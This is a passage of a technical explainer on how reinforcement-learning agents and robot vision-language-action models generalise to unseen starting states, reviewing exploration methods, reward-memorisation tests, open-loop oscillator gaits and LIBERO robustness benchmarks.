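The agent always starts at A in training and soon settles on the route through B. A test that starts it at C uses a new starting state, but the agent can reach C during training, so it could have memorised the right move there if it had explored the detour. It cannot reach D from the training level because it cannot move walls or doorways. Starting at D therefore tests whether the agent can apply what it learned to a state it could not have practised. Random starts in a training maze only test states like C.

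Weltevrede and colleagues show that a policy that is optimal in every reachable state must also be optimal from every reachable test start. This guarantee does not extend to unreachable test starts. Longer exploration still helped their four-room agents in new layouts too, and the researchers think this is probably because the agents learned better internal features.

Their later paper, *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, includes a small experiment on unreachable starts. An agent begins at the end of one arm of a cross and must reach the centre. Each of the four training levels has its own starting arm and background colour. PPO learned all four perfectly but did not generalise to a white background. Agents that also trained from the other arms in each colour did much better.

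These agents used a method called Explore-Go, which creates random starts by opening each training episode with a random number of exploratory steps. The agent then treats the state it has reached as the start. In the four rooms, with 200 training levels and 200 unreachable test levels, this raised the test scores of both DQN and PPO, although PPO's training score was lower. It also helped in continuous-control tasks. Another method explored throughout training and covered more of the possible states and actions, but it generalised less well. This may be because its estimates of future reward were less accurate, though the paper does not claim to have proved this.

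The continuous-control tasks in the table include both reachable and unreachable starts. In Acrobot and Cartpole, the agent's actions change everything the seed sets, so a new start is usually close to a state the agent can reach. In Reacher and Thrower, the agent cannot move the goal, so it cannot reach a start with a new goal. Unreachable starts are not always harder, since Reacher agents handled new goals well while Acrobot agents trained on few seeds struggled with new starts.

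### Random rewards without a visible level

Zhang, Ballas and Pineau also tested whether agents memorise random rewards. They divided the states into three bins, which in Cartpole depended on the angle of the pole. With probability p, they multiplied the reward in a bin by a random number β between −1 and 1, which stayed fixed for a given seed. They trained the agents on the altered rewards and scored them on the original ones.

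Agents trained on one seed learned the altered rewards. Agents trained on 100 seeds mostly ignored the alterations and learned the original task, but their performance collapsed at p = 1. The researchers concluded that the networks lacked the capacity to memorise so many random rewards. But 100 seeds with three bins each have at most 300 multipliers, and the maze networks had memorised nearly all the signs that mattered among the 4,000 in 1,000 levels.

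A different explanation fits Cartpole better. A maze agent can see which level it is in, but the four numbers in Cartpole describe only the cart and the pole. An agent that cannot tell the seeds apart learns from the average reward over all of them. If r is the original reward, this average is

(1 − p) r + p × (average of β) × r = (1 − p) r,

because β is zero on average. At p = 0.5 the reward is half as large but still favours the same behaviour, and at p = 1 nothing is left to learn from. This explanation works less well for Thrower. Agents there could throw to new goals, so their input must have shown the goal, which could also have identified the seed. Yet they too found the random rewards much harder to memorise with 100 seeds.

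Cartpole is a weak test of memorisation. It gives one point for every step that the pole stays up, so an agent trained on altered rewards still has a reason to keep the pole up if it finds any positive ones. It can then do well on the original task despite having learned the wrong rewards.

### Wider starts and noisy sensors

Zhang, Ballas and Pineau next made the Thrower tests harder by multiplying the starting state by up to 100 and, in a separate test, by adding random noise to the agent's input. All the scores below are from unseen seeds.

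| Training seeds | Ordinary starts | Starts multiplied by 100 | No input noise | Input noise, variance 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −101.1 | −110.3 | −99.1 | −114.8 |
| 10 | −53.7 | −70.7 | −52.7 | −103.0 |
| 100 | −49.7 | −58.9 | −49.8 | −93.7 |

The wider starts lowered the scores of the one-seed agent and the 100-seed agent by about nine points each, so the size of the drop can't be used to tell which one had overfitted. The one-seed agent's overfitting was already clear from its low score on ordinary unseen starts.

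The drop in score under input noise is a misleading measure of overfitting on its own. The agent trained on 100 seeds lost 44 points, while the overfitted agent lost only 16. The overfitted agent may have lost less partly because its score was lower to begin with. Noise also does little harm to an agent that hardly uses its input, and none to an agent that has no input.

### Walking without looking

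Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, built agents with no input. Each joint of a simulated body follows a wave that depends only on time:

desired angle of joint i = aᵢ sin(θᵢ(t) + φᵢ) + bᵢ.

Here aᵢ is the size of the swing, bᵢ its midpoint and φᵢ its timing relative to the other joints. The phase θᵢ advances at one speed while the sine is positive and at another while it is negative, roughly like a leg swinging forward and then pushing back. A search program tries different settings and keeps those that earn the most reward. The resulting policy is open-loop, like a sequence found by the Brute.

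The table compares these oscillators with three reinforcement-learning algorithms after one million training steps. SAC is a widely used algorithm that rewards the agent for varying its actions, and DDPG is an older algorithm.

| Task | Oscillators | PPO | DDPG | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,235 | 796 | 265 | 4,514 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,400 | 1,770 | 11,267 | 10,538 |
| Hopper | 1,241 | 1,817 | 1,240 | 4,039 |
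| Swimmer | 356 | 334 | 25 | 240 |
| Walker2d | 1,508 | 1,817 | 563 | 3,192 |

The oscillators beat PPO in three of the five tasks and SAC in one, with about a dozen adjustable numbers. (PPO has exactly the same score and error margin in Hopper and Walker2d, which may be a copying error.)

Raffin and colleagues then added noise to one of the trained agents' sensors or made it fail. SAC's scores fell quickly, while the oscillators' scores stayed the same. A SAC agent trained with the noise learned to ignore that sensor, so the sensor had not been necessary. Random pushes of 5 newtons, about 50 per episode, did affect the oscillators.

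Moving the policies from a simulator to a real, cat-sized four-legged robot was a larger disturbance. SAC's speed fell by 95 per cent, from 0.81 to 0.04 metres per second, and the oscillators' speed fell by 35 per cent, from 0.55 to 0.36. SAC had learned jerky, high-frequency commands that the real motors could not follow well, whereas the oscillators' commands are smooth by design.

An open-loop policy can therefore recover from a disturbance if the environment makes errors shrink. Suppose a push moves a body a distance x from its usual motion, and each later step multiplies that distance by λ. After n steps the error is λⁿx. With λ = 0.8, about 1 per cent of the error remains after 20 steps, even though the policy does not respond to the push. In a maze λ is 1, because an agent that is one cell off its route stays one cell off. For a falling pole λ is greater than 1, and at 1.2 the error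 would be 38 times as large after 20 steps.

Sticky actions, which sometimes repeat the previous command, would probably disturb such a gait very little. The real robot receives 60 commands per second, and even at two cycles per second, the fastest rhythm in the search range, successive commands differ by at most about a fifth of the swing. Raffin and colleagues did not test the gait with sticky actions.

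The robots did use some feedback, because a motor controller compares each joint's actual angle with the desired one and adjusts the force accordingly. Raffin and colleagues count the controller as part of the environment rather than the policy, which is reasonable because robots usually come with one. The oscillators cannot get a robot up after a fall, because nothing in the policy responds to falls.

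### Robot arms that reach for the old place

Varying the starting state has become an important test for robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models. These neural networks take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the can of soup in the basket", and output movements. Most of them learn by imitating recorded demonstrations.

Researchers usually test vision-language-action models on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from shifts in object positions too small to see, so the test starting states are hardly held out.

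Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested larger changes in *LIBERO-Plus*. They shifted the arm's initial joint angles by 0.1 to 0.5, and in a separate test they moved the target object or added other objects. The table shows success rates for five of the ten models they tested.

| Model | Training | Original LIBERO | Changed robot start | Changed object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Imitation | 76.5% | 4.1% | 31.6% |
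| OpenVLA-OFT | Imitation | 97.1% | 37.2% | 77.1% |
| π0 | Imitation | 94.2% | 6.6% | 70.4% |
| UniVLA | Imitation | 95.2% | 50.3% | 34.3% |
| RIPT-VLA | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 97.5% | 36.7% | 76.5% |

The layout figures don't show that several models coped well with extra objects but did much worse when the target had moved. When Zhou and colleagues moved the target by increasing distances, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded once it was more than 0.2 units from its usual place, while π0.5, a newer imitation-trained model, had some success up to about 0.4. The arm tended to reach for the old position, and in one demonstration it closed its gripper on empty air after the researchers had removed the object.

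An arm could easily have moved into most of the changed starting poses, so they are reachable in Weltevrede and colleagues' sense. But a model that only imitates recordings never acts during training, so it learns only from what the recordings contain. Reinforcement learning could in principle take the arm beyond the recordings, because the arm makes its own mistakes and learns from them.

RIPT-VLA is OpenVLA-OFT trained further in LIBERO with a reward for success, yet its scores on changed starts were within a percentage point of the original model's. Its training method discards any situation in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, so a model that already succeeded 97 per cent of the time may have had little left to learn from. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) similarly reports that further training π0.5 with PPO on the usual LIBERO scenes changed its success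 rates with swapped object positions by no more than four points.

Both models were trained by imitation and then by reinforcement learning in scenes that hardly varied, so these results do not show how a policy trained entirely by reinforcement learning, or from varied starts, would perform. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) reports a more favourable result from different tests. Fine-tuning with PPO made the execution of movements substantially more robust than further imitation did, while robustness to visual changes was about the same with either method.

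The final LIBERO-Plus benchmark is harder than the tests in the table because Fei and colleagues removed tasks that most models could solve. The best of their ten models succeeded from 46 per cent of changed robot starts. Newer models in *RoboSeed* (2026) and *JevVLA* (2026) reached 61 and 66 per cent, but changed robot starts were still the hardest category for both. Moved objects also remain difficult in LIBERO-PRO, where a policy in *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) succeeded 93 per cent of the time with reworded instructions but only 18 per cent with changed positions.

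Some of these drops may depend on which starting states the tester chooses. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026) addresses this by fixing every combination of starting state and disturbance in advance and testing every model on the same set.

More varied training helps mainly with the features that vary. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 additional recordings that varied the cameras, lighting, backgrounds and other details, but did not change the robot's starting state or move the targets. Success with new camera positions rose from 56 to 93 per cent, while success with new robot starts rose only from 22 to 30 per cent. *RageVLA* (2026) placed every object at random in the training data and gave the policy the objects' positions as an input. As the test objects moved further from their usual places, this policy's success rate fell far more slowly than that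 of π0.5.
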